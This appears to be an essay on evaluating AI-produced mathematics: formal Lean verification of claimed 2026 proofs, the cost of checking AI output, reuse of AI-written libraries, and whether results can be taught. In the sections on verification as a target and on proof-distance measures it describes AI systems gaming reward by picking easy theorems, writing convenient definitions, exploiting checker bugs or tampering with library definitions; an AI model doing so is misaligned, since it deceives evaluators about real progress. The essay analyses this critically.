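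A blueprint makes it easier to compare a formal proof with the written one. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a blueprint as a map of a proof that shows every formalised statement and how the statements depend on one another. If each lemma in the written proof has its own entry on the map, a reader can see where the two differ.

### Kepler and Fermat

According to the Kepler conjecture, no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales's proof combined hundreds of pages of reasoning with large computer calculations. After years of work, referees at the *Annals of Mathematics* could not certify all of it, so Hales set out to have a computer check it. The project finished in 2014. He estimates that it took about 20 work-years and produced about 500,000 lines of proof.

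Most mathematicians who produced computer-assisted proofs lacked the resources for this, so the field developed less demanding standards. According to Klowden and Tao, authors now supply code that others can rerun, confine the calculations to clearly stated lemmas, and provide extra data for checking that the results make sense. These conventions grew out of controversies over proofs such as Hales's and that of the four-colour theorem, and are not the rules of a particular journal. Professional bodies have also started to address AI. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* mentions related material from the International Mathematical Union's publishing committee, the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics and the American Mathematical Society.

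Formal checking has since become much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its Claude model had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines of Lean. Claude translated a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's existing proof and did not discover new mathematics. The earlier formalisation took years, though its code was only 1/26 as long. The two projects used different software and proved different theorems, so comparing them is a poor measure of how much faster the work has become. Hales wrote that autoformalisation had become "a practical reality in 2026".

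In 2014, the absence of a formal proof meant very little, because hardly anyone could produce one. An AI company that publishes a major theorem without a formal proof today should explain why, although in some fields the necessary definitions may not yet exist in Lean.

### Navier–Stokes

Reports that OpenAI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem didn't specify which version. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium prizes, asks for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a smooth flow with no outside force stays smooth forever, in unlimited space or in a space that repeats like wallpaper. Statements C and D say that a flow can break down in those two settings when a smooth outside force acts on it. OpenAI claimed to have proved C and D. According to *The Positive Defect Problem*, A and B remained open in September.

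OpenAI released 616,000 lines of Lean alongside its paper and described the code as a formalisation of the paper's results. Soon after the release, Gamburd (2026) wrote in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole paper. Bastounis and colleagues tested whether the Lean code matched OpenAI's description.

They found that the paper and the Lean code differ in places. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the size of a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The closest result in the Lean code needs m + 5, so it is weaker. The code also bounds a quantity involving pressure differently, and it proves that bound by a different argument.

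The extra derivative may well be harmless, since the functions have derivatives of every order. But a mathematician who borrowed the paper's version of the lemma would be relying on something Lean had not checked. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, so their preprint does not refute OpenAI's result. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct, and say it needs the same peer review as any other.

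OpenAI has a formal proof of breakdown with an outside force, and a written proof that still needs human checking. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger result than OpenAI's, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On the same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no proof that a person could read. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* predicted that checking would probably take weeks. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full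 confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed their statement.

The proof did well on each check that applied to it. Two tools confirmed that the theorem was identical to Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had reported a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib more than a year earlier, so it is very unlikely that anyone shaped the statement to suit this proof.

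Andrew Sutherland of MIT compiled all 175,187 modules of the code and ran them through Lean's kernel again, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). He found that the five main theorems use only the three standard axioms. Two independent checkers, nanoda and con-leche, also accepted the proof. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them.

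Understanding AI concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs. This is possible, since several checkers failed together in the summer. But it is much less likely because some checkers have their own proofs of soundness, and programmers now know about the earlier bugs.

No written proof existed to compare with the code. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks without finding an error and released a draft explanation of the methods. Readers will have to check whether this and later explanations describe what the code does. Alpöge's note is not a reliable guide, because he wrote that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

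The checked code also proves a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Headlines about "the generalised Riemann hypothesis" can give the impression that the proof covers more.

In early December, the theorem was formally verified but not officially recognised. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance". The institute expects that reaching "rigorous human understanding" will be arduous. Its prize rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, and it had not decided whether to award the prize to Alpöge. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's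 president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before AI. The institute says that the principles behind the rules still hold, and that these principles concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

A rival proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, a 900-page draft written without AI, became public within hours of Alpöge's. Mathematicians were still working through it the following week, whereas software had checked the 17 million lines of Alpöge's code in a day. The code was much easier to verify, even though nobody can read it from beginning to end.

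### Results without a proof checker

Most AI output has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs automatically. Its verifiability is a matter of degree, best measured by how much work it takes to check. Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. A strategy report or a large change to a program may take almost as long to check as to write.

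Suppose a worker could do a job in w hours. An AI system produces a version that takes c hours to check and is good enough with probability p. If it isn't good enough, the worker does the job from scratch. Using the AI system then takes c + (1 − p)w hours on average, which saves time only if c is less than pw. For a four-hour job and an AI system that succeeds half the time, checking must take less than two hours. This assumes that the worker catches every bad version. Otherwise, the worker also has to account for the consequences of faults found later.

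Tests are easy to run on code, but they cover only the behaviour that someone thought to test. In METR's study, maintainers who read the code rejected many changes that had passed the tests. Programmers can also use Lean to prove that a program meets a formal specification, but the specification can be wrong in the same way as the definition in the Fermat example. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the program return a list in alphabetical order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because nothing requires the list to contain the original items.

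An empirical claim can be checked by rerunning the published analysis on the published data, which may take an afternoon and will catch mistakes in the calculation. Finding out whether the claim is true may require new data, which can be expensive and may still leave a wide range of possible effects, as in the laboratory trial of language models.

When an AI system produces more claims than anyone can check, a random sample can still give an estimate of the error rate. If 30 randomly chosen claims are all correct, the error rate is probably below 10%, because a large collection with 10% errors would pass that test only about 4% of the time. This method requires the claims to be reasonably independent. The checker must also choose the sample, because a producer could pick the claims that are most likely to be right.

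A report whose claims can each be confirmed in a minute can be far more valuable than an equally accurate one that takes a week to check. Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology, Delhi, told The Indian Express that companies should not flood researchers with unverified proofs and expect them to check the proofs without pay. A company can do more of the work itself by supplying its data and code, exact page references or a formal proof.

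### Correct but not worth having

Lean checks a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even just as it checks a proof of a major theorem. Sundararajan points out that it can also prove "junk" theorems such as 1/0 = 0, which is true in Lean because the system defines division by zero that way for convenience.

Even a verified proof of an important theorem may be what Klowden and Tao call "odorless", meaning that it looks well written but gives little sense of why the theorem is true or where else the method might work. Gamburd recalls that Wolfgang Haken, who helped prove the four-colour theorem, saw little point in a complete printout of every logical step and asked who wanted to see it, since it would have filled perhaps 30,000 pages.

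DeMillo and Lipton say that a machine-verified proof conveys a single bit of information, verified or not, which underestimates how useful that bit can be. Mathematicians have proved many results that assume some form of the Riemann hypothesis. If a machine verified a proof of a strong enough form, those results would no longer depend on an unproved assumption, even if nobody understood why the hypothesis holds.

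Verification can also become a target. Gamburd argues that AI companies train their systems on whether a proof checker accepts their proofs, and that nothing in this training rewards readable proofs. A proof checker is much harder to fool than the learned verifiers that failed under heavy selection. But a system rewarded whenever Lean accepts a proof can also earn that reward by choosing easy theorems, writing a convenient definition or exploiting a bug. Klowden and Tao add that someone could, in theory, tamper with definitions in Mathlib that thousands of other proofs use.

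Evaluators can prevent much of this if they fix the statement before the system starts, stop the system from changing the definitions, and run several checkers. These precautions help ensure that the result is correct, but they give the system no incentive to write a proof that people can follow, so evaluators have to assess that separately.

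## Judging a result by whether others can reuse it

Anyone can build on a verified theorem by citing its statement, even if nobody understands the proof. Many proofs also contain lemmas that other theorems need, definitions that make new questions easier to ask, or methods that work on other problems, and some come with useful code.

Asher and Pellegrino (2026), in *Lean Census*, compare a theorem in Lean to a function in a program, because other code depends only on the theorem's statement. An author who needs a small fact partway through a proof can prove it on the spot or state it beforehand as a named lemma. Lean accepts either, but other proofs can use only the lemma. A 500-line proof with 40 facts proved on the spot therefore gives other people one result to reuse, while the same argument split into lemmas gives them 41.

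David Bessis describes a much larger case in *The fall of the theorem economy*. Early in 2026, the startup Math Inc produced a Lean formalisation of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It ran to 200,000 lines and had no clear set of definitions and lemmas through which others could use it. Contributors to Mathlib, Lean's shared library, had been working on the same theorems for years. Bessis thinks little credit remained for anyone who made Math Inc's code reusable.

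### Definitions that earned little credit

Bessis, a mathematician who left academia to found a machine-learning company, is best known for proving the K(π,1) conjecture for finite complex reflection groups, a classical problem about spaces associated with certain groups of symmetries. His proof relied on a definition from his earlier preprint on algebraic structures called Garside categories. He never submitted that preprint to a journal, and it left out hundreds of pages of routine detail.

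Solving the conjecture made his reputation, but he considers the definitions better work. He calls the David who solved the conjecture "a social parasite" of the David who wrote the definitions. Once he had them, he found the preprint's main theorem easy to state and prove. Other mathematicians have cited the preprint dozens of times, and a 700-page book on Garside theory uses its terminology and fills in much of the missing detail.

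This is one man's judgement of his own career. The conjecture also helped to show that the definitions were good, and Peter Scholze, a Fields Medallist whom Bessis quotes, says that mathematicians need the right problems to find the right definitions and can't do it by pure thought. Still, a count of solved problems would include the conjecture but not the definitions. Many datasets for training and testing AI have the same gap, since they pair theorems with proofs and leave out work such as finding the right definitions, as Frieder, Bayer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Data for Mathematical Copilots*.

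### Acceptance into Mathlib

One way to measure reuse is to see whether a shared library accepts a lemma and whether other people's proofs then use it. Mathlib's volunteer maintainers want code that is general, fits the rest of the library and will be easy to maintain. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* warns that machine-written code was still far below this standard in March 2026. The guide gives no data for this, and much stronger models have appeared since.

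A small trial in *MathlibLemma* (2026) gives some idea of what it takes to get AI-generated lemmas into Mathlib. An AI system produced 1,506 proofs that passed Lean's checks. The researchers chose six of the lemmas, cleaned up their names and style by hand, and submitted them. Maintainers merged three and rejected one because Mathlib already covered it. The other two had been neither merged nor rejected when the paper appeared. These results can't be used to estimate the acceptance rate for the other 1,500, because the researchers had selected and edited these six.

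The first review usually takes a few weeks, but just under 2,000 contributions were open in September 2025, so a decision can take much longer. After that, it seems reasonable to allow at least another year for other people to find and use the lemma. A developer could inflate the number of accepted lemmas by submitting many small, easy ones. They could also inflate the number of calls by splitting one proof into a chain of lemmas, each calling the one before, so only calls from other people's work should count.

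A result can also be good even if maintainers reject it or nothing else in its library calls it. Maintainers may turn down good mathematics outside their own interests because they would have to look after it. Of the libraries that Asher and Pellegrino studied, Mathlib has the largest share of results that nothing else in the same library uses, since it exists mainly for people working outside the library.

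### Measurements of AI-written Lean

Asher and Pellegrino compared three libraries in which people review every contribution with four that AI systems wrote with little or no line-by-line review. One of the four, Tau Ceti, has nearly three times as many lines as Mathlib. In the table, an "inline claim" is a fact proved on the spot, "text used once" is the share of the code that belongs to results that exactly one other result uses, and a "private result" is one that no other file can use.

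| Library | Written by | Inline claims per theorem | Text used once | Private results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | People | 0.21 | 31% | 1.1% |
| CSLib | People | 0.31 | 36% | 4.1% |
| PhysLib | People | 0.64 | 43% | 3.4% |
| FormalFrontier | AI | 0.81 | 37% | 17.2% |
| Tau Ceti | AI | 0.89 | 42% | 14.0% |
| CSLib Frontier | AI | 1.61 | 51% | 18.7% |
| Atlas | AI | 3.22 | 61% | 37.1% |

The AI-written libraries prove more facts on the spot and hide more of their results. They also have a smaller share of instances, which are declarations that let Lean apply a general theorem to a particular structure automatically. Instances make up 0.8% to 3.2% of declarations in the AI-written libraries and 5.4% to 10.7% in the human-written ones. The two groups differ less clearly in how much of their text is used only once, because two AI-written libraries, FormalFrontier and Tau Ceti, fall within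 the human range.

Some of this may reflect what the code is for. Mathlib's community keeps an archive of one-off proofs, which have 0.89 inline claims per theorem, the same as Tau Ceti. But only 3.3% of the archive's results are private, so purpose doesn't explain the difference in the share of private results. Age may matter too, because people have been reorganising Mathlib for years. Asher and Pellegrino haven't tested whether their statistics improve when someone reorganises a library, and seven libraries are too few to isolate the effect of AI authorship.

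Some of these differences are also easier to fix than others. Anyone can make a private result public by deleting a word, but turning inline claims into well-chosen lemmas takes judgement.

### Using a method or citing a theorem

The best-documented reuse of an AI result from 2026 concerns OpenAI's counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture. Its method starts from complex numbers of absolute value 1. If u is one of these numbers, the points x and x + u are exactly one unit apart. To get many such pairs, one needs many values of u and a set of points in which adding them to a point usually gives another point of the set. Erdős's own example, a square grid, does this with whole numbers and i, the square root of −1. The AI proof uses an infinite sequence of ever larger number systems, which supply enough values of u to refute the conjecture.

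In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) rewrote an AI's proof around two general lemmas. They made one lemma more general than they needed, and suggest that this may help readers who want to modify the method. Will Sawin, one of the nine authors, noticed that the argument could work with a single prime number, where the AI had used many. The AI had also reused existing mathematics. Earlier researchers had built sequences of number systems like those in the AI's proof and applied them to error-correcting codes and sphere packing.

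Other papers soon applied the method to new problems. In June, *Congruent copies of finite patterns in planar point sets* (2026) extended it from pairs of points to copies of a whole pattern. In July, *The Minkowski grid has robustly many repeated distances* (2026) combined the number systems with a technique from combinatorics to find point sets in which every fairly large subset repeats a distance. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) moved an older construction into number systems of this kind.

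A citation count would count these papers the same way as Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026), which mentions the AI result as background. Senger uses a different approach to work on the opposite question, an upper bound on the number of unit distances, and released his paper because of the recent interest. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) falls in between, because it refines the original result without applying the method to a new problem. Someone has to read the proofs to tell these kinds of paper apart.

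This reuse took only a month or two, but the problem was famous and nine experts had rewritten the proof within days. For most results, it would be fairer to wait a few years before judging. The number of follow-up papers is also becoming easier to inflate, because AI can help produce variations on a method. GPT-5.6 Pro had an important role in the minimal-distance proof, and ChatGPT helped with an earlier manuscript that led to the Minkowski grid paper. A count of the different problems a method has helped solve would be harder to inflate than a count of papers.

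### Maintaining code

Code is reusable only while it works with current versions of the software it depends on, so a good test is whether anyone keeps it working through several updates of that software. When Asher and Pellegrino tried to build FormalFrontier, a collection of 44 libraries, ten did not build completely, though only about 1% of the collection's modules were missing. This result covers a single point in time, so it is weak evidence about long-term maintenance.

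Rewriting a result can be a good sign. Mathlib's contributors once replaced a particular construction of fractions with a description of the property that defines a system of fractions, so that their theorems would apply to any construction with that property. A rewritten result should be judged by whether other people's code can still use it. The number of updates is a poor measure, because an automated tool can keep thousands of unused lines working.

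### How far apart are two proofs?

If software could recognise when two proofs share a method, people would not have to read every follow-up paper. In *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?*, Nikolaou (2026) tested 19 measures of how much two proofs differ, using proofs that there are infinitely many primes. A good measure should place a rewritten version of Euclid's proof closest to the original, Goldbach's related proof further away, and Furstenberg's proof, which uses topology, furthest away.

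Comparing the proofs as written failed. On a scale where 1 means identical, the rewritten version scored 0.51, Goldbach's proof 0.50 and Furstenberg's 0.51. Measures based on what each proof depends on did much better. If X and Y are the sets of everything that two proofs ultimately rely on, one such measure is

similarity = |X ∩ Y| / |X ∪ Y|,

the number of shared items divided by the number in either set. Two proofs that each rely on 100 items and share 80 would score 80/120, or 0.67. Nikolaou repeated the test in Lean with 19 proofs of three theorems. On average, this measure gave 1.00 for rewritten proofs, 0.66 for similar ones and 0.45 for very different ones.

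Another group of measures compares what the proofs compute. Given a finite list of primes, each proof can produce a prime missing from it. For 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof multiplies them and adds 1 to get 211. Goldbach's proof gives 17. Furstenberg's proof looks the most different from Euclid's, but with the natural choice at one step it also gives 211, so the two are the same by this standard.

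The dependency measure is awkward for judging reuse because someone who reuses an argument properly, by calling a lemma from the library, can seem to have used a different argument. One Lean proof cited Mathlib's version of Euclid's argument instead of spelling it out. It scored 0.66 against Euclid's proof, while Goldbach's proof scored 0.88.

Nikolaou found no single measure safe to optimise, since none met all ten of his conditions for safe use. If developers rewarded an AI system for proofs that seem new, the system could exploit changes that the measure should ignore but doesn't, such as renaming variables, adding detours, splitting lemmas into smaller ones or replacing a lemma with an equivalent from another part of the library. He recommends reporting several measures together and counting a proof as new only if it differs on several of them. This would make gaming harder, though a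 system could still learn to satisfy the whole set.

Nikolaou himself decided which proofs were similar, and has not yet tested his judgement against other mathematicians'. The study also covers only three elementary theorems. Reuse usually involves a different theorem, which is where the measures are weakest. None of them reliably detected the same idea in proofs of different theorems. Those proofs had an average dependency score of 0.50, mostly because they drew on the same basic parts of Mathlib, compared with 0.58 for proofs of the same theorem.

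### Reuse by machines

AI systems may become the main users of formal mathematics, and they may not need short statements or good documentation. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library, called "merely true", for AI-generated mathematics. In *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, thequantummilkman writes that the library would accept proven statements regardless of duplication, generality or documentation. This could also reduce the workload of Mathlib's reviewers.

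If an AI system uses a lemma to prove something people want, that counts as reuse even if no one can read the lemma. But some obstacles to reuse affect machines as much as people. An AI system can't use a result marked private in another file, and a theorem with needlessly narrow conditions won't apply to a wider case. Frieder and colleagues note that formal libraries often define the same concept, such as a graph (a network of points and links), in several ways. A theorem about one version can't be used with another until someone proves how the two are related.

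There is little evidence on how much AI systems reuse earlier results. Asher and Pellegrino cite a study of two systems that built their own libraries of lemmas and rarely used them again. That may not matter if proving a lemma afresh takes less work than finding the old one. A direct test would compare how many new theorems an AI system proves on the same budget with and without the library, using theorems whose proofs the library doesn't already contain.

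### Results that end a subject

Some results are valuable because they settle a question, even if nobody needs their methods again. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) used AI to search papers on Banach spaces, a central topic in analysis, for questions earlier researchers had left open. They argue that answering even a minor question can clarify the literature. One of their main results, on a problem another mathematician proposed, is that some algebras of a certain type cannot arise from a standard construction on Banach spaces. Anyone hoping to prove that all such algebras arise this way can now stop trying, without using any part of the proof.

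Low reuse is therefore ambiguous, because people may have ignored a result or had no further need of it. It helps to ask who was waiting for the answer. Kevin Beanland, who proposed two of the other problems, had wanted to extend a classification of operators (maps between spaces) to a related type, but the natural way to do this depended on an open question. The AI-generated proof, which the two Acuavivas checked by hand, gives the answer he needed. He can use the result knowing only its statement, and in a few years it should be clear whether he or anyone else has used it to build the classification.

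## Judging a result by whether it can be taught

A mathematician such as Beanland can use a theorem knowing only its statement, without learning anything from the proof. Researchers can test whether a result is teachable by checking whether people who have studied it do better on new problems, without it in front of them, than similar people who have not.

### A test with learners

An evaluator first chooses people who might learn from the result, such as graduate students in the field, and tests them on some problems to find out what they can already do. The evaluator then randomly divides them into two groups. One group studies the AI system's output while the other spends the same time on comparison material. Both groups then work on unseen problems without AI or the material they studied. The effect of the output is the first group's gain between the two tests minus the second group's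 gain.

Suppose the group that studied an AI-written proof goes from 20% to 50%, and the other group goes from 20% to 35%. The effect of the proof is 15 percentage points, because the first group would probably have gained the other 15 from practice and an hour's thought about the subject.

The second group's reading material determines what the test can show. If the group reads only the theorem's statement, the difference between the groups measures how much the AI's proof teaches beyond the statement. If it reads an expert's proof of the same theorem, the difference shows whether the AI's proof teaches better or worse than the expert's. If it does nothing, almost any text would look good by comparison.

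The hardest part is finding problems for the final test. If they are too similar to the original, people can solve them from memory. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a problem that would work well. Richard Schwartz, a geometer at Brown University, had earlier proved that a paper strip must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide to be twisted into a smooth Möbius band. For First Proof, he replaced the paper with a surface of triangles whose sides stretch or shrink. Quoting his theorem doesn't solve this version, but someone who understands the old proof can rebuild it for the new surface.

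Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew his earlier proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, and thought someone who didn't know it might need years. He was guessing, since no one has compared two such groups of students on the problem. Three of the four AI systems solved it, all by translating his proof.

Someone other than the producer should write the final problems and keep them secret. Otherwise an explanation could simply contain the answers, as the lessons in Texarkana did.

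### Chess lessons from AlphaZero

The best example of such a test comes from chess. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from AlphaZero that people did not have, and to teach them to grandmasters.

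AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position along the way, its neural network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for a list of weights, v, such that

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ comes from the preferred continuation, z⁻ comes from a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Among the lists that satisfy this, they took the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero. They call such a v a concept. It represents something that the preferred plan has more of than the alternatives. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

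This produced far too many candidates, including familiar ideas and ones that applied to a single position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether each concept could help a weaker AI player. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than 20% of the positions for that concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained copies of the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and these copies learned the concept more slowly. Requiring a student that did not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates. They also required the concept to fit AlphaZero's games better than human ones, which removed 27.1% of those left after the teaching stage.

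Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

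| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Together | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four players improved, but the human study had no comparison group. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, although Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two sets at random. The players may also have learned only that the answers tended to be strange, and looked for strange moves. Schut and colleagues reply that players at this level look for unobvious ideas anyway, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Even if the lessons did nothing, and each player was equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would improve one time in 16.

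The paper's statistics seem too favourable. It reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and says that results improved for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The total gain across these 13 concepts is 11 puzzles, and no set of whole numbers that fits this pattern has a standard error below about 0.3. The average gain could still be more than twice its standard error, but results from the same player are not independent, so even that comparison overstates the evidence.

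Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one. If untaught players kept solving 25% of the puzzles and taught players solved 47%, a trial would need about 70 final puzzles in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 12 puzzles per player, that means at least six players in each group, and probably more, because some players are better at these puzzles than others. The study makes it plausible that people can learn ideas a machine found by itself, but it can't show how often this works.

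The AI student was useful for filtering concepts, but its results were a poor guide to whether people would learn them. All 13 concepts in the human study had passed the teaching test on the AI student, yet the grandmasters improved on only eight.

The lessons also contained no written explanation. Schut and colleagues found the concepts difficult to put into words without oversimplifying them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a pawn move, which creates a weakness that allows a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards. A result can evidently be taught through well-chosen examples, at least when the learners are experts used to studying that way.

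### Why ratings of clarity are not enough

Asking readers whether an explanation is clear would be much easier than testing them, but readers can approve of an idea they can't yet apply. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study's preprint, gives an example. One concept involved using extra space on the board instead of trying to win back a lost pawn. A grandmaster who studied AlphaZero's plan wrote that it "seems convincing to me", so a questionnaire after the lesson would probably have recorded a success. On a new puzzle with the same concept, however, the grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move and rejected it because of a reply that AlphaZero had an answer to.

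The final test can also understate what people learned. Grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the last puzzles and then chose a more familiar one. Their answers counted as wrong even though they may have learned part of the idea. An evaluator can catch some of these cases by asking people to explain their answers, as Schut and colleagues did, and marking the explanations separately.

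Whether people can check a solution is another convenient substitute for whether it can be taught. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) trained language models on grade-school mathematics. Rewarding the models only for correctness made their solutions harder for people with limited time to check. The researchers then trained one model to write correct solutions that a smaller model would accept, and another to write wrong solutions that would fool it, while the smaller model learned to tell them apart. People became better at checking the first model's solutions, but it solved fewer problems than a model trained only for correctness.

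That experiment used models far weaker than those of 2026, so the size of the drawback it found is now mostly of historical interest. It also measured whether people could judge the solution in front of them, which doesn't show that they learned from it, since a reader can confirm every line of a proof and still not know how to begin a similar one.

### Referees' marks for exposition

First Proof provides more recent evidence that correct AI solutions can be hard to follow. In the second batch, the organisers told referees to place a correct and comprehensible solution no lower than "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations, so a pass is little evidence of good writing. According to Abouzaid and colleagues, the referees repeatedly found that AI systems explained routine parts in meticulous detail and glossed over the hardest steps. Some solutions relied on "standard arguments"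 for a key step, or cited papers that did not contain the claimed result. An expert may be able to fill such a gap, but a student would usually get stuck there, where there was most to learn.

For the third batch, in October 2026, about 30 experts marked correctness, exposition and attribution separately, without knowing which system had written each solution (First Proof, *Third Batch*, 2026). ProofCouncil, an academic team's harness that uses models from several companies, did best, solving nine of the ten problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that only four of ProofCouncil's submissions received full marks for exposition. A First Proof press release (2026) describes exposition as generally weak and adds that a third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average scores.

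The referees also assessed citations, judging them adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and in seven of ProofCouncil's. Learners use citations to find the background they lack. In the second batch, several solutions to Schwartz's problem reused his terminology, and even his labels, without mentioning his paper. A student trying to understand those solutions would not have known that the most useful thing to read was the paper they came from.

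The referees' marks are ratings, so a high mark does not show that anyone learned anything. A low mark is probably more informative, because if an expert in the field cannot follow an argument, people with less background are unlikely to. The marks also can't show whether exposition improved between the batches, because both the problems and the scoring changed.

The third batch also doesn't show that greater accuracy requires less clarity. Kirchner and colleagues changed what they rewarded and measured the effect, whereas First Proof compared finished systems. ProofCouncil may have done better on correctness than on exposition because its developers worked harder on correctness.

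### Proofs that are too smooth

Tao thinks that having an AI system polish the writing, an obvious remedy, can go too far. When a mathematician has struggled with part of a proof, the text usually shows traces of it, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation, which he calls natural friction. Readers can use these traces to see where to slow down and to pick up some of the field's unwritten knowledge. An AI system that polishes the text may remove them along with the typos and awkward phrases. The proof then becomes "easy to read and hard to learn from", because its routine and difficult steps look equally easy.

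First Proof's human contributors each had to supply some of this information in a short statement about what was new in the solution, how the proof worked and how hard the problem had been. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy wrote that they had laid out their proof "somewhat in reverse" and identified one corollary as especially novel. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov wrote that the main idea in theirs was to notice a connection with a known conjecture. Their proof also contains a nontrivial technical argument that a student might easily have mistaken for the main idea.

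Tao's evidence that friction helps readers is his experience with a 1991 paper by the analyst Jean Bourgain, which he covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out. But Tao is an exceptional learner, and other readers may have given up on the same pages. Thurston's papers on foliations were also difficult, and people left the field. Tao's experience suggests that the struggle helped him, but it doesn't establish that friction helps most readers, or how much of it is useful.

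The learner test could settle this. One group would study a proof with its signs of difficulty, a second a polished version, and a third the polished version with notes marking the hard steps. If the third group did as well as the first, AI-polished proofs would need only better notes. To write those notes, someone would still have to know which steps were hard. A human author remembers the false starts, but Tao points out that current AI tools reveal little about how they reached a solution, especially when a company keeps the model's workings secret.

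Tao also proposes that a result should not be published unless its authors can show that they are able to give a clear, expert-level talk on it, with correct attributions. He would regard a proof that nobody can properly explain as incomplete, even if software has verified it. This rule is easier to apply than a trial with two groups of learners, and it ensures that at least one person has understood the proof. Questions from the audience would be a better check than the talk, which an AI system could write. Alpöge's own note suggests that he would have failed Tao's test on the day he announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

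Keeping a proof secret is different from keeping it out of journals until someone can explain it, because secrecy prevents other people from working out an explanation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical foundation. The company did not release the 1,147-page proof, and a committee of five physicists said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before its release. Waiting may prevent an embarrassing error, but nobody outside the group can learn from the proof until it is public.

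### Learners, long proofs and later explanations

One objection to judging a result by whether it can be taught is that the answer depends on the learner. Theodore Slaman and Dariusz Kalociński needed several days to solve the problem they contributed to First Proof. One referee thought an expert who knew certain earlier papers well could solve it in a few hours. A first-year student might learn nothing from a proof that such an expert understands in an afternoon. Schut and colleagues chose top grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could learn ideas beyond it, and they say other players may need different teaching.

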